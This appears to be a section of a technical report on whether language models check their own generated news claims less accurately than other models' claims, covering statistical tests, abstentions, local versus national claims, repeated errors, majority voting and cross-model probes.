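In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates a clustered standard error for questions that come in groups, which increases when answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on a mathematics test with 10 translations of each problem and 1.10 on a reading test with only three or four questions per passage.

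The self effect in the news claims would no longer be significant at the 5% level if clustering multiplied the standard error by 1.4. An increase that large seems quite likely with 14 or 15 claims per article. A factor of 1.88 would give $p \approx 0.15$.

However, both checkers judged the same claims, and Miller points out that a paired comparison is more precise because some of the variation in difficulty cancels out. In his example, a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores cuts the variance of the difference by a third.

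McNemar's test, the standard paired test for right-or-wrong results, counts only claims that exactly one checker got wrong. Nobody outside the research team knows how many mistakes the two checkers share, but the error totals limit the possible values of $p$. If they share none on GPT-4o's claims, 33 claims were misjudged only by GPT-4o and 12 only by GLM-4. The exact test then gives $p \approx 0.002$, and any overlap makes it smaller. On GLM-4's claims, $p$ lies between 0.03 and 0.31, depending on the overlap. The difference between the checkers is therefore clear on GPT-4o's text if one ignores clustering, but there may be no real difference on GLM-4's text. The test also counts abstentions as not wrong, which favours the more cautious GLM-4.

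The same test on GLM-4's 45 articles, with 10 wrong verdicts against GPT-4o's 2, gives a $p$ between 0.008 and 0.04. Clustering matters less here because each article counts once. But this difference is the largest of several that could have been chosen, so the $p$ makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

Repeating the experiment at temperature 1 did not change the ranking of the checkers on either set of claims, but it adds little evidence because it reused the same claims.

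Even with perfect data on these claims, we could learn little about models in general from a study of two. Żatuchin illustrates this with data from an experiment on preference, in which five models chose between descriptions of products, films and research papers written by people and by each of the five models. In a regression on the individual choices, models favoured their own text, with an estimate 3.9 standard errors from zero. But the results for different pairings of models differed about four times as much as chance in individual choices would predict, so the regression's standard error was far too small.

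His alternative is a permutation test. It shuffles which judge counts as the author of which text, recalculates the self effect for every possible shuffle, and counts how often the result is at least as large as the real one. Five models allow 120 arrangements, and the preference for one's own text was 1.9 points ($p = 0.14$). With two models, there are only two arrangements, so the smallest possible $p$ is 0.5 however many claims are tested.

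Testing more models would make a self effect easier to detect. Żatuchin estimates that a study of five models with 200 choices per pairing would detect a five-point effect 66% of the time. Increasing the choices to 3,000 per pairing would raise that to 85%, and using eight models with 200 choices per pairing would raise it to 86%.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known experiments on self-preference and compared the results with a baseline from judgements that didn't include the judge's own text. Against this baseline, half of the reported effects lost statistical significance.

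### Other tables of generators and checkers

The closest counterpart with more models is *VaxGuard* (Ahmad, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of vaccine misinformation. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA3, PHI3 and Mistral wrote 60,000 short texts about COVID-19, HPV and influenza vaccines. Half were supposed to be accurate. For the other half, the prompt asked for misinformation of the kind spread by, for example, a fearmonger or a religious conspiracy theorist. All five models then classified the texts and had to answer with a single digit, so they couldn't abstain.

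This table gives the share of texts that each checker classified correctly.

| Texts written by | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA3 | PHI3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| PHI3 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Mistral | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

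Ahmad and colleagues remark on Mistral's inability to detect its own misinformation, of which it caught only 31%. But Mistral's texts were hard for all five checkers. GPT-4o also caught only 31%, and the best checker caught only 53%. Similarly, PHI3 had the lowest score of any checker on its own text, but also on the texts of three of the other four models.

Error rates are an estimated 1.4 points higher on average in the additive model when a language model judges its own text. In the permutation test, 24 of the 120 arrangements give an effect at least that large, so $p = 0.20$. Both figures are calculated from the rounded scores. The test isn't very sensitive, because three of the five sets of texts were so easy that a self effect could hardly show up.

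Mistral's texts may have been hard to judge because some of the labels were wrong. The labels came from the prompts, and people checked only a tenth of them. If Mistral sometimes wrote something accurate when asked for misinformation, a checker that correctly called it accurate would be marked wrong. All five checkers almost never flagged Mistral's accurate texts but missed about half or more of its supposed misinformation, as one would expect if some of it was accurate.

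The paper also gives conflicting F1 scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o as checkers of Mistral's texts. Its discussion reports 0.87 for GPT-3.5 and 0.63 for GPT-4o, while its detailed results report 0.63 and 0.48. The lower scores are probably correct, because they agree with the precision and recall listed beside them. If the higher scores were correct, Mistral alone would be the worst checker of its own texts, instead of tying with GPT-4o.

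Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) found the opposite of Yao and colleagues. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, they asked five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, to write two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 films and 1,000 books. Every model then judged every statement, with "I don't know" as an option. For the book statements, each model judged its own more accurately than the other four did.

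| Experiment | What the models checked | Change in error rate when a model checks its own text |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Atomic claims | +3.3 points |
| Yao and colleagues (GPT-4o and GLM-4 only) | Whole articles | +10.4 points |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Vaccine texts | +1.4 points |
| Dutta and colleagues | Statements about films | −3.7 points |
| Dutta and colleagues | Statements about books | −5.1 points |

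All the changes in this table are calculated. For both films and books, the real arrangement gives a larger advantage than any of the other 119, so $p$ is 0.008, the lowest value possible with five models.

The experiment can't separate accuracy from consistency, because Dutta and colleagues had no independent record of what happens in the films and books and took each statement's label from the model that wrote it. Suppose a model writes that a character dies at the end of a film and labels the statement true, but the character survives. If the model later judges the statement true, it is marked correct, while a checker that correctly judges it false is marked wrong. This inflates self-evaluation scores by an unknown amount. Yao and colleagues avoided the problem by having people verify the claims.

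The strongest evidence for a self effect comes from a different kind of task, answering questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open-weight models gave 20,394 wrong answers to such questions. All six then judged every wrong answer without being told which model had given it. After adjusting for how permissive each checker was and how convincing each generator's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the checker had produced it, and the effect was significant for all six models.

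For the false claims in the study by Yao and colleagues, the equivalent figure is 2.0, calculated only from claims that got a verdict. The 95% confidence interval is 1.1 to 3.7 if the verdicts are independent. The figure of 2.0 is just below the range for the medical models.

Jin and colleagues also tested a smaller sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Unlike GLM-4, each model was more lenient with its own answers than with other models', accepting more of them by 5 to 14 points when they were right and 6 to 36 points when they were wrong. The wrong answers were the models' own mistakes rather than errors that somebody had requested, so they are closer to the ones a newsroom would get by accident, although a question about a scan is very different from a news story.

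## Finding which kinds of claim go unchecked

An editor can't tell from an overall error rate which claims a checker will struggle with. Yao and colleagues therefore sorted their claims by whether they were national or local news, whether they were true or false, and whether they described a lasting state or an event. Most of the differences they found were in how often the checker gave a verdict, not how often its verdicts were wrong.

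### National and local news

The date of the Paris Olympics opening ceremony is a national or international claim, and the location of the Watertown rave is a local one. This table gives the share of claims on which each checker failed at temperature 0.

| Claims written by | Checker | National | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 38.9% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | GLM-4 | 50.8% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4 | GLM-4 | 42.0% | 73.6% |
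| GLM-4 | GPT-4o | 31.0% | 74.7% |

The failures that Yao and colleagues call "errors" include abstentions and right verdicts with wrong reasons, as well as wrong verdicts. When GPT-4o checked its own claims, 315 of its 353 failures were abstentions. Across all four pairings, the calculated shares are 89% abstentions and 5% wrong verdicts. So the 79.6% failure rate on local claims does not mean that GPT-4o misjudged four-fifths of them.

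The published tables don't split the abstentions into local and national, but the totals limit how they could be divided. Even if all 38 of GPT-4o's other failures were on local claims, it must have abstained on at least 61% of its own local claims and at most 39% of its national ones, so it declined to judge local news more often. These figures don't show whether its local verdicts were also less accurate.

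The local results come from few stories. GPT-4o's 201 local claims, at 14 or 15 per article, represent about 14 articles. Still, the gap is more than 30 points in every pairing, which a few unusual stories probably wouldn't explain.

### True and false claims

Abstentions also explain most of the difference between true and false claims. The percentages here are calculated from the published counts.

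| Claims written by | Checker | Abstentions on true claims | Abstentions on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 11% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | GLM-4 | 15% | 70% |
| GLM-4 | GLM-4 | 12% | 51% |
| GLM-4 | GPT-4o | 8% | 40% |

GPT-4o gave a correct verdict, with either correct reasons or no reasons, on 87% of its own true claims and 38% of its own false ones. Abstentions account for 45 points of that 49-point gap, wrong verdicts for 3, and correct verdicts with wrong reasons for 1.

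Yao and colleagues suggest that true claims are easier because they are more likely to appear in the training data. That is plausible, but the subject of the claims may also matter. Many of the true claims in a fabricated story are background, such as that Kobe Bryant retired in 2016 or that the tennis player Aryna Sabalenka is Belarusian, while the false ones are mostly about the invented event. GPT-4o would probably have no trouble recognizing a false background claim, such as that Sabalenka is Polish.

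*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found the opposite pattern with real headlines. ChatGPT was unsure about 13 of 20 true headlines but only 2 of 20 false ones, and it correctly rejected the other 18 false ones. The test was small and the model is now very old, but the result shows that true claims aren't always easier to check. True headlines often report new events that may not be in a model's training data, while a false headline may be outlandish enough to reject on general knowledge.

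The categories also overlap. If the local stories contain a larger share of false claims, the gap between true and false claims explains part of the local gap, but it can't explain all of it. Even if all 201 of GPT-4o's local claims were false, and it failed on local and national false claims at the same rate of 62%, it would fail on 62% of local claims and 46% of national ones, a gap of 16 points. The actual gap is 41 points, so something else about local news makes it hard to check.

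### Lasting states and events

"Aryna Sabalenka is Belarusian" describes a state, which stays true for a long time. The claim that the women's final of the 2024 Australian Open took place in Margaret Court Arena on 27 January describes an event, which has a time, a place and participants. Yao and colleagues expected models to do better on states because documents mention them repeatedly.

The results support this at some temperatures but not at others. The table shows the share of correct verdicts that came with either correct reasons or no reasons, and these figures are again calculated.

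| Claims written by | Checker | States, temp. 0 | Events, temp. 0 | States, temp. 1 | Events, temp. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 50.5% | 48.9% | 79.8% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o | GLM-4 | 45.7% | 36.5% | 77.1% | 25.7% |
| GLM-4 | GLM-4 | 51.8% | 48.5% | 74.5% | 41.6% |
| GLM-4 | GPT-4o | 54.0% | 57.7% | 82.5% | 50.5% |

At temperature 0, GPT-4o is barely better at checking states than events in its own articles, and slightly worse in GLM-4's articles. At temperature 1, it scores 32 to 51 points higher on states than on events.

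Yao and colleagues explain this by the kind of information each claim needs. They think a higher temperature may help the model recognise patterns in claims about states, which rest on broad, consistent data. Claims about events depend on specific details, so the extra randomness could make the model contradict itself and lose confidence.

The tables can't confirm this, because the verdicts at temperature 1 are majorities of five answers, while those at temperature 0 are single answers. The study doesn't report single answers at temperature 1, or how often the five agreed. The explanation is also doubtful, because a higher temperature doesn't give a model more information about Sabalenka's nationality, and majority voting should remove much of the variation that a higher temperature adds.

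When the temperature rose from 0 to 1, GPT-4o gained 55 correct verdicts on its own state claims and lost 64 on its event claims, so its total fell only from 344 to 335. Gains and losses also nearly cancel in the other three pairings, where the total changes by at most 4. The explanation does not predict this. Temperature also made little difference to the split between national and local news. GPT-4o's failure rate on its own local claims went from 79.6% to 76.6%.

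A clerical error could produce this pattern. If the "state" and "event" labels were scrambled in the temperature 0 results, each group would contain both kinds of claim, so the two groups would get similar scores and the totals would not change. This is only a guess, and checking it would require the claim-by-claim data. If it is right, the temperature 1 figures are the reliable ones, and states are much easier to check than events. Otherwise, temperature has a large effect that nobody has properly explained. Quoting the gap at only one temperature would therefore be misleading.

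### Does training coverage explain the gaps?

According to Yao and colleagues, all three differences arise because models judge best what their training data covers well. They expect national news to get more coverage than local news, lasting states more than events, and true claims more than false ones.

A rival explanation is that some claims describe made-up events, so there is no record a model could have learned from. If the researchers invented the Watertown rave, no document describes it, and training a model on every page of the local paper wouldn't help. More local training data could help models check claims about real events that got little coverage, but checking a claim about an invented rave may require someone to call the parks department.

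The dates of the stories are a problem for the simplest version of the coverage account. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models, including the version of GPT-4o that Yao and colleagues used as a checker, on 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025. GPT-4o's answers were sharply worse for events after the end of October 2023, and it declined to answer 99% of those questions. All 15 example claims listed by Yao and colleagues concern 2024, so GPT-4o's training data covered hardly any of these events, national or local.

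A model could still use older facts to check a claim, as with the story of Kobe Bryant's comeback. One example claim puts the opening ceremony of the 2024 Summer Olympics in Bangkok, but the Olympic organisers chose Paris in 2017, so a model whose training ended in 2023 can reject it. The check still depends on coverage, but of related facts rather than the event itself.

Abstention also depends on how developers trained the model to handle gaps in its knowledge. Pęzik and colleagues told every model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate, yet refusal rates for the period after a model's training data ended ranged from 13% for Google's small Gemma 3 4B to 99% for GPT-4o. A model with the same gaps as GPT-4o but less tendency to abstain would have left fewer local claims unjudged and probably got more of them wrong.

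### A test with facts from Wikipedia

Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, avoided the problem of invented events. They started with 26,803 sentences based on Wikipedia, each stating a simple fact, such as that the musician Paul Mounsey comes from Scotland. A model paraphrased each sentence and then made a false version by changing one detail, so that Mounsey came from Ireland. The same model then answered yes or no to whether each sentence contained misinformation. This is self-evaluation with planted errors, as in the news study, but every false sentence has a true counterpart that the model could have learned.

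GPT-3.5 Turbo detected only 21.9% of the falsehoods it had planted when it answered directly. When prompted to reason step by step, it broke the sentence into parts, wrote down related information about each, and detected 58.2%. GPT-4 Turbo improved by almost the same amount, from 23.3% to 58.4%. Some of the improvement came from labeling sentences false more readily. Calculated from the published precision, GPT-3.5 Turbo's false rejection rate rose from about 4% to 11%, a much smaller increase than the one in its detection rate.

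To test whether coverage mattered, Kadotani and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. They added up the views for the two things each sentence connects, such as Mounsey and Scotland, and divided the sentences into 20 groups from least to most popular. GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning step by step, generally detected more falsehoods in the more popular groups, with a rank correlation of 0.574 ($p = 0.008$). Averaging within groups removes a lot of noise, so popularity would probably predict the verdict on a single claim less well.

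They also measured the model's knowledge more directly, by blanking out the key detail and asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to fill it in ten times. The more often it filled in the right answer, the more likely it was to catch the false version. This is better evidence than the page views, because a famous person's page can get millions of visits without making an obscure fact about them any better known.

So coverage matters when there is something to know. The experiment can't show how much it matters for invented local news, where there may be nothing to know. The models also couldn't abstain, so missing knowledge mostly led them to accept false claims. They were already old when the paper appeared in November 2025, so their detection rates are weak evidence about current models.

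The planted errors weren't a close match for natural ones either. When GPT-3.5 Turbo filled in a blank wrongly, it typically chose the planted falsehood about 3% of the time. Kadotani and colleagues point out that this is well above the chance rate of 0.8%, but most of the model's own mistakes still differed from the planted ones.

### Evidence from other models and claims

Popularity has a less consistent effect on newer models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared what models knew about 600 entities, divided into three popularity groups by the number of facts Wikidata recorded about them. From the least to the most popular group, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.47, but its precision fell from 0.69 to 0.62. It produced more of the known facts about popular entities, but a smaller share of its statements was correct. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures, and Llama 4 Scout hardly changed.

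Results for claims after the training cutoff conflict. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy was 70.1% on items from before 2024 and 48.7% on much later ones, as the coverage account predicts. But *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* found that GPT-4o was more accurate on claims from after its cutoff (80.5%) than on earlier ones (72.6%). These figures must leave out abstentions, since GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of the claims and still scored 73% overall. It may have done well on recent claims partly by giving no verdict on the hard ones. A claim published after the cutoff can also concern an older event, and models may detect false claims from their wording.

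Regional differences in fact-checking accuracy are a closer parallel to local news. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that models were less accurate on statements from the Global South than on those from the Global North. Thinner coverage of the Global South may explain the gap, but the statements may also differ in other ways.

For obscure subjects, models know less and there is also less outside evidence to check their claims against. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) audited 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that models wrote from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94% to 56%, while the share found false stayed under 2%. The rest were unverifiable. Yao and colleagues labelled every claim true or false, so a person who didn't know the prompt might also have been unable to settle some of the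 local claims they labelled false.

### Separating poor coverage from invented events

A checker's abstentions are a poor way to distinguish the two explanations, because models treat obscure things and non-existent things much alike. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 terms and names, such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", by recombining parts of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in a huge collection of text. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and name type, abstention rates for invented names correlated at 0.755 with those for rare real names, but at only 0.322 with those for common ones. A model that declines to judge the rave might well also decline to judge a real village fair.

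Another approach is to ask the checker what it based its verdict on. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, using GPT-4o-mini and 800 AI-written false claims about eight events after its training cutoff. The model reported no reliable basis for 398 of the claims. For another 370 it relied on general knowledge, such as that the World Economic Forum doesn't implant microchips in people. It claimed to recall specific facts for only one.

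Even among topics that were clearly national or international, the share of claims with no basis ranged from 17% for the World Economic Forum to about 60% for topics such as the Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. Topics with the same label, such as "national", can therefore differ a lot in how much a checker can know about them.

The model's reports about its own knowledge had some value. Guo and colleagues had it rate how believable claims were, from 1 to 7, while playing various US adults. On average, it rated true claims 1.27 points above the false claims it could assess from general knowledge, but only 0.28 points above the false claims it had no basis for assessing.

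Guo and colleagues repeated the questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose training data runs to January 2025 and so covers the 2024 events. It reported no basis for judging 105 of the 240 false claims used in the main experiment, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini's 108. They explain that the claims never circulated, so training data can cover an event without providing a basis for judging an invented detail about it. This result is the best support for the rival explanation, though Gemini may apply a stricter standard for what counts as a reliable basis.

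With claim-by-claim data, researchers could at least separate the overlapping categories in the news study. The standard method is a logistic regression, for example

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,[\text{local}] + \beta_2\,[\text{false}] + \beta_3\,[\text{event}]$$

where $p$ is the probability that the checker abstains and each bracket is 1 if the description fits the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient $\beta_1$ then measures the effect of local news among claims that are alike in the other two respects. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* used a regression of this kind on GPT-3.5's mistakes. The model misjudged 41.2% of claims stated as facts and 21.3% of those expressed as opinions, which works out at 2.6 times the odds of a mistake. After adjusting for features such as language and the age of the claim, the ratio was 2.7, so those features didn't explain the difference.

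Regression can separate the effects of poor coverage and invention only if the test set contains both real and invented local events, all dated before the checker's training cutoff. Suppose GPT-4o judged a real concert held in Watertown in the summer of 2022 and an invented one from the same summer. If it abstained equally often on both kinds of event, poor coverage would be enough to explain the local gap. If it usually confirmed the real events and abstained only on the invented ones, the gap in the news study would come mostly from asking about events that never happened.

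## Testing for mistakes that generator and checker share

One possible explanation for the gap between self-evaluation and cross-evaluation is that the same false association in a model's weights leads it both to write an error and to approve it.

This can only happen if the model held the false belief. In one request, Yao and colleagues asked for a report of Aryna Sabalenka winning the 2024 Australian Open final on 20 January, a week before the real match. A model can put this date in its article without believing it. But if the model adds, without being asked, that Sabalenka first won the tournament in 2022 rather than 2023, that error could well come from a false belief.

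The study counts both kinds of error as false claims and doesn't record whether the request or the model introduced them. Planted errors probably account for most of them, partly because the researchers added dates and places to the claims, so one planted date can make a series of claims false. For example, the claim that Zheng Qinwen was competing in her first Grand Slam final on 20 January 2024 is false only because of the date.

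Shared belief could still explain the gap. GPT-4o accepted only 21 more of its own false claims than GLM-4 did, so the whole difference could arise if 21 of the 532, or 4%, came from GPT-4o's own false beliefs.

### How often a model approves its own wrong answers

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) compared a model's own errors with planted ones. They asked Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. Gemma approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones.

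GPT-4o also wrote wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions for Gemma to judge. Gemma accepted about 31% of the plausible ones and about 1% of those from an unrelated subject. (Both figures are calculated from the paper's measures of sensitivity and bias.) Gemma was therefore much better at catching GPT-4o's deliberate errors than its own.

That doesn't show that authorship itself matters. Gemma's own wrong answers all came from questions it had failed, while the planted ones were spread over questions of all kinds, and it could answer about three-quarters of the full set. Planted errors often contradict information the model has learned, which its own errors usually don't do. The same is probably true of news, so a test set full of planted errors may make self-evaluation look better than it is.

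Gemma also rejected 32% of its own wrong answers, so a model doesn't always approve an answer that came from a false belief. Judging a finished answer seems to draw on partly different information from producing one. The probability Gemma assigned to a wrong answer while writing it did not help predict whether it would later reject that answer, but the confidence it stated afterwards predicted this fairly well. When it rejected a wrong answer, it nearly always offered a new one, which was right about a third of the time.

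### Errors that a model repeats every time

Self-evaluation is most likely to miss the errors a model makes every time it is asked. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these *self-consistent errors* in *Too Consistent to Detect*. To find them, they took a model's answer to a question at temperature 0 and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as inconsistent if even one differed. A separate language model decided whether two answers meant the same thing by testing whether each implied the other.

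This definition is strict. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, the chance that all 15 samples match is $0.95^{15}$, or 46%. At 99%, the chance is 86%. Some errors that count as inconsistent therefore still recur in nearly every sample.

Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent errors and self-consistent errors, which a model repeats when asked again, in nine Qwen and Llama models answering trivia and science questions. The models had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. All nine models date from 2024, and the trend may not continue in current ones.

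The researchers then tested how well various methods tell wrong answers from right ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figures below are averages over four models and two sets of questions.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
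|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Variation in meaning among 10 samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal states | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Classifiers reading both models' internal states | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The second row is closest to self-evaluation of news. Asking the model works moderately well for errors that vary but poorly for errors that stay the same, as expected under the shared-belief explanation.

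The third method does worse than chance on self-consistent errors, almost by definition. It treats variation as a sign of error, but these errors don't vary, while some correct answers do. Ganesh and Shokri (2026) similarly find in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that detection methods in general detect consistency rather than correctness.

### Reading a second model's internal states

Tan and colleagues found that different models rarely make the same errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen's error was self-consistent. This is encouraging for cross-evaluation, although in other experiments models from different companies shared more errors than expected by chance.

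The 9.6% measures overlap in generating errors, but a checker has to judge them, so Llama would not necessarily catch the other 90.4%. It may give some of the same wrong answers sometimes, though not every time, and it may accept an answer it would never have produced itself. Llama is also five times the size of the Qwen model, so it probably makes fewer errors, which would reduce the overlap.

The last row of the table shows how much a second model can add. Tan and colleagues call their method a *cross-model probe*. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text, whether an answer is wrong. One probe reads the states of the model that wrote the answer. A second model then reads the same question and answer, without writing anything, and another probe reads its states. The final error score is a weighted average,

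$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{generator}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{second model}}$$

where $\lambda$ is whatever weight worked best on a separate set of answers.

Adding the second model raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86. When the researchers trained the probes on one set of questions and tested them on the other, adding the second model raised the average from 0.75 to 0.83. The second test is closer to real use, since a newsroom would need the classifier to check new stories that weren't in its training data.

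A second model can help even if it is no better than the first. On science questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on that model's own states scored 0.825, and one on the states of the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.813. Together they scored 0.845, so the smaller model's states evidently contained some information that the larger model's lacked.

A newsroom that uses GPT-4o over the internet can't apply this method, because OpenAI doesn't provide access to the model's internal states. The method also needs labelled examples for training. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a simpler version that needs no labels. They measure how surprised the second model is by the answer, using its perplexity,

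$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the second model gives to the $t$-th of the answer's $T$ tokens, which are words or parts of words. In their example, Llama 3 8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability. If that probability were 2% and the year were a single token, the perplexity would be 50. A confident "1941" would score close to 1.

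On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, this signal had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Results were mixed on trivia questions, which are more like fact-checking. When Llama 3 8B had a passage to consult, its own perplexity scored 0.885, compared with 0.772 for Qwen2.5-7B's. A second model therefore isn't always better at detecting errors, especially when the first model is uncertain about the answers it gets wrong.

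### Why voting leaves repeated errors in place

When Yao and colleagues took a majority vote of five verdicts sampled at temperature 1, the number of wrong verdicts rose in all four pairings. The error rates here are calculated and leave out abstentions.

| Claims written by | Checker | Wrong, temp. 0 | Wrong, temp. 1 | Error rate, temp. 0 | Error rate, temp. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 33 | 42 | 8.6% | 10.9% |
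| GLM-4 | GLM-4 | 15 | 29 | 4.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | GLM-4 | 12 | 14 | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| GLM-4 | GPT-4o | 9 | 12 | 2.2% | 2.9% |

Wrong verdicts rose from 48 to 71 in self-evaluation and from 21 to 26 in cross-evaluation. The self effect, estimated with the additive model used earlier, grew from 3.3 to 5.7 percentage points.

Voting can only remove mistakes that a checker makes less than half the time. If a checker gives the wrong verdict with probability $q$ each time and never abstains, the chance that a majority of five is wrong is

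$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}q^k(1-q)^{5-k}$$

For $q = 0.2$ this is 6%, so voting removes most of the error. For $q = 0.6$ it is 68%, and for $q = 0.9$ it is 99%. A checker whose weights contain the wrong date will probably approve it nearly every time, and sampling four more verdicts from the same weights won't help.

Voting also helps less with verdicts than with the mathematics problems researchers often test it on. If a model gets a sum right only 40% of the time, the correct answer can still win the vote if the wrong answers are all different. A true-or-false question has only one wrong verdict, so all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

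Even with more options, voting often does harm. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers from each of two small models on 198 hard science questions with four options. Compared with a single answer, voting lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose by 3 or 4 points because voting helped a lot on a minority of questions. A newsroom that looked only at the average would miss that voting made many errors more likely.

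Agreement among the answers isn't a reliable sign of correctness either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1 answered questions from the same science test 50 times each. On questions where at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Reasoning before answering also affects how often errors repeat. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this by switching reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. But the models were also wrong much less often, and the share of problems on which they got fewer than half of their answers right fell from 37%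 to 14% on average. A newer checker that reasons may therefore make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o but repeat the ones it does make more often.

### What else changed at temperature 1

Repeated errors explain why voting didn't reduce the number of wrong verdicts, but not why the number rose, since an error that a checker makes every time should appear in both runs. GLM-4's wrong verdicts on its own claims rose from 15 to 29, which is fairly unlikely to be chance. McNemar's test gives a $p$ between 0.0001 and about 0.05, depending on how many errors the two runs share, though the test ignores the clustering of claims within articles.

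The two runs differed in both temperature and the number of answers. A higher temperature could turn a "no assessment" into a guess, which the vote could then preserve. The totals partly fit this explanation. At temperature 1, GLM-4 gave 14 more wrong verdicts, 10 fewer abstentions and 4 fewer correct verdicts on its own claims. GPT-4o gave 9 more wrong verdicts, 5 fewer abstentions and 4 fewer correct verdicts on its own claims. But GPT-4o abstained slightly more on GLM-4's claims at temperature 1, so the higher temperature didn't consistently reduce its abstentions.

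Yao and colleagues also don't say how they settled votes without a majority. If a checker answers "true" twice, "false" twice and abstains once, the result could be any of the three, depending on the rule.

The runs may differ more than their totals suggest. GPT-4o's abstentions on claims from its own articles fell from 88 to 30 for lasting states but rose from 227 to 280 for events. If the labels are right, at least 111 of its 697 claims switched between a verdict and an abstention.

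The five separate verdicts on each claim would help show whether the extra errors in self-evaluation come from shared beliefs or from the randomness of temperature 1. If shared beliefs are the cause, most of those errors should be unanimous, whereas randomness should produce many three-to-two votes. A run with a single answer per claim at temperature 1 would also separate the effect of temperature from that of voting.

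### Models that agree with themselves

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found that models whose verdicts match what they wrote can be worse in one respect, even though a pipeline builder might prefer them to models that contradict their own articles for no good reason. They tested ten models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, by asking each to write something with a given property and then judge whether its text had that property. For example, a model might write an example of the sunk cost fallacy and then say whether it is valid. They ran 12 such tests, scoring each so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

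The researchers then compared these scores with how often the models reproduced 215 physician-confirmed mistakes in medical conversations. After adjusting for scores on medical exam questions, models that agreed with themselves more also made more of these mistakes (log-odds coefficient 1.116, $p = 0.036$). Agreement scores had a standard deviation of 0.21, so an increase of one standard deviation works out to about 26% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

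This is much weaker evidence for shared beliefs than it first appears. The analysis has 440 data points, each pairing a model with a medical concept such as epilepsy, but they come from only about nine models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts within the same model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 and was not significant ($p = 0.66$). If a false belief about epilepsy led a model both to make a mistake and to approve it, agreement should predict mistakes within a model too. Some other difference between the models could explain the result, and the researchers note that their data are observational.

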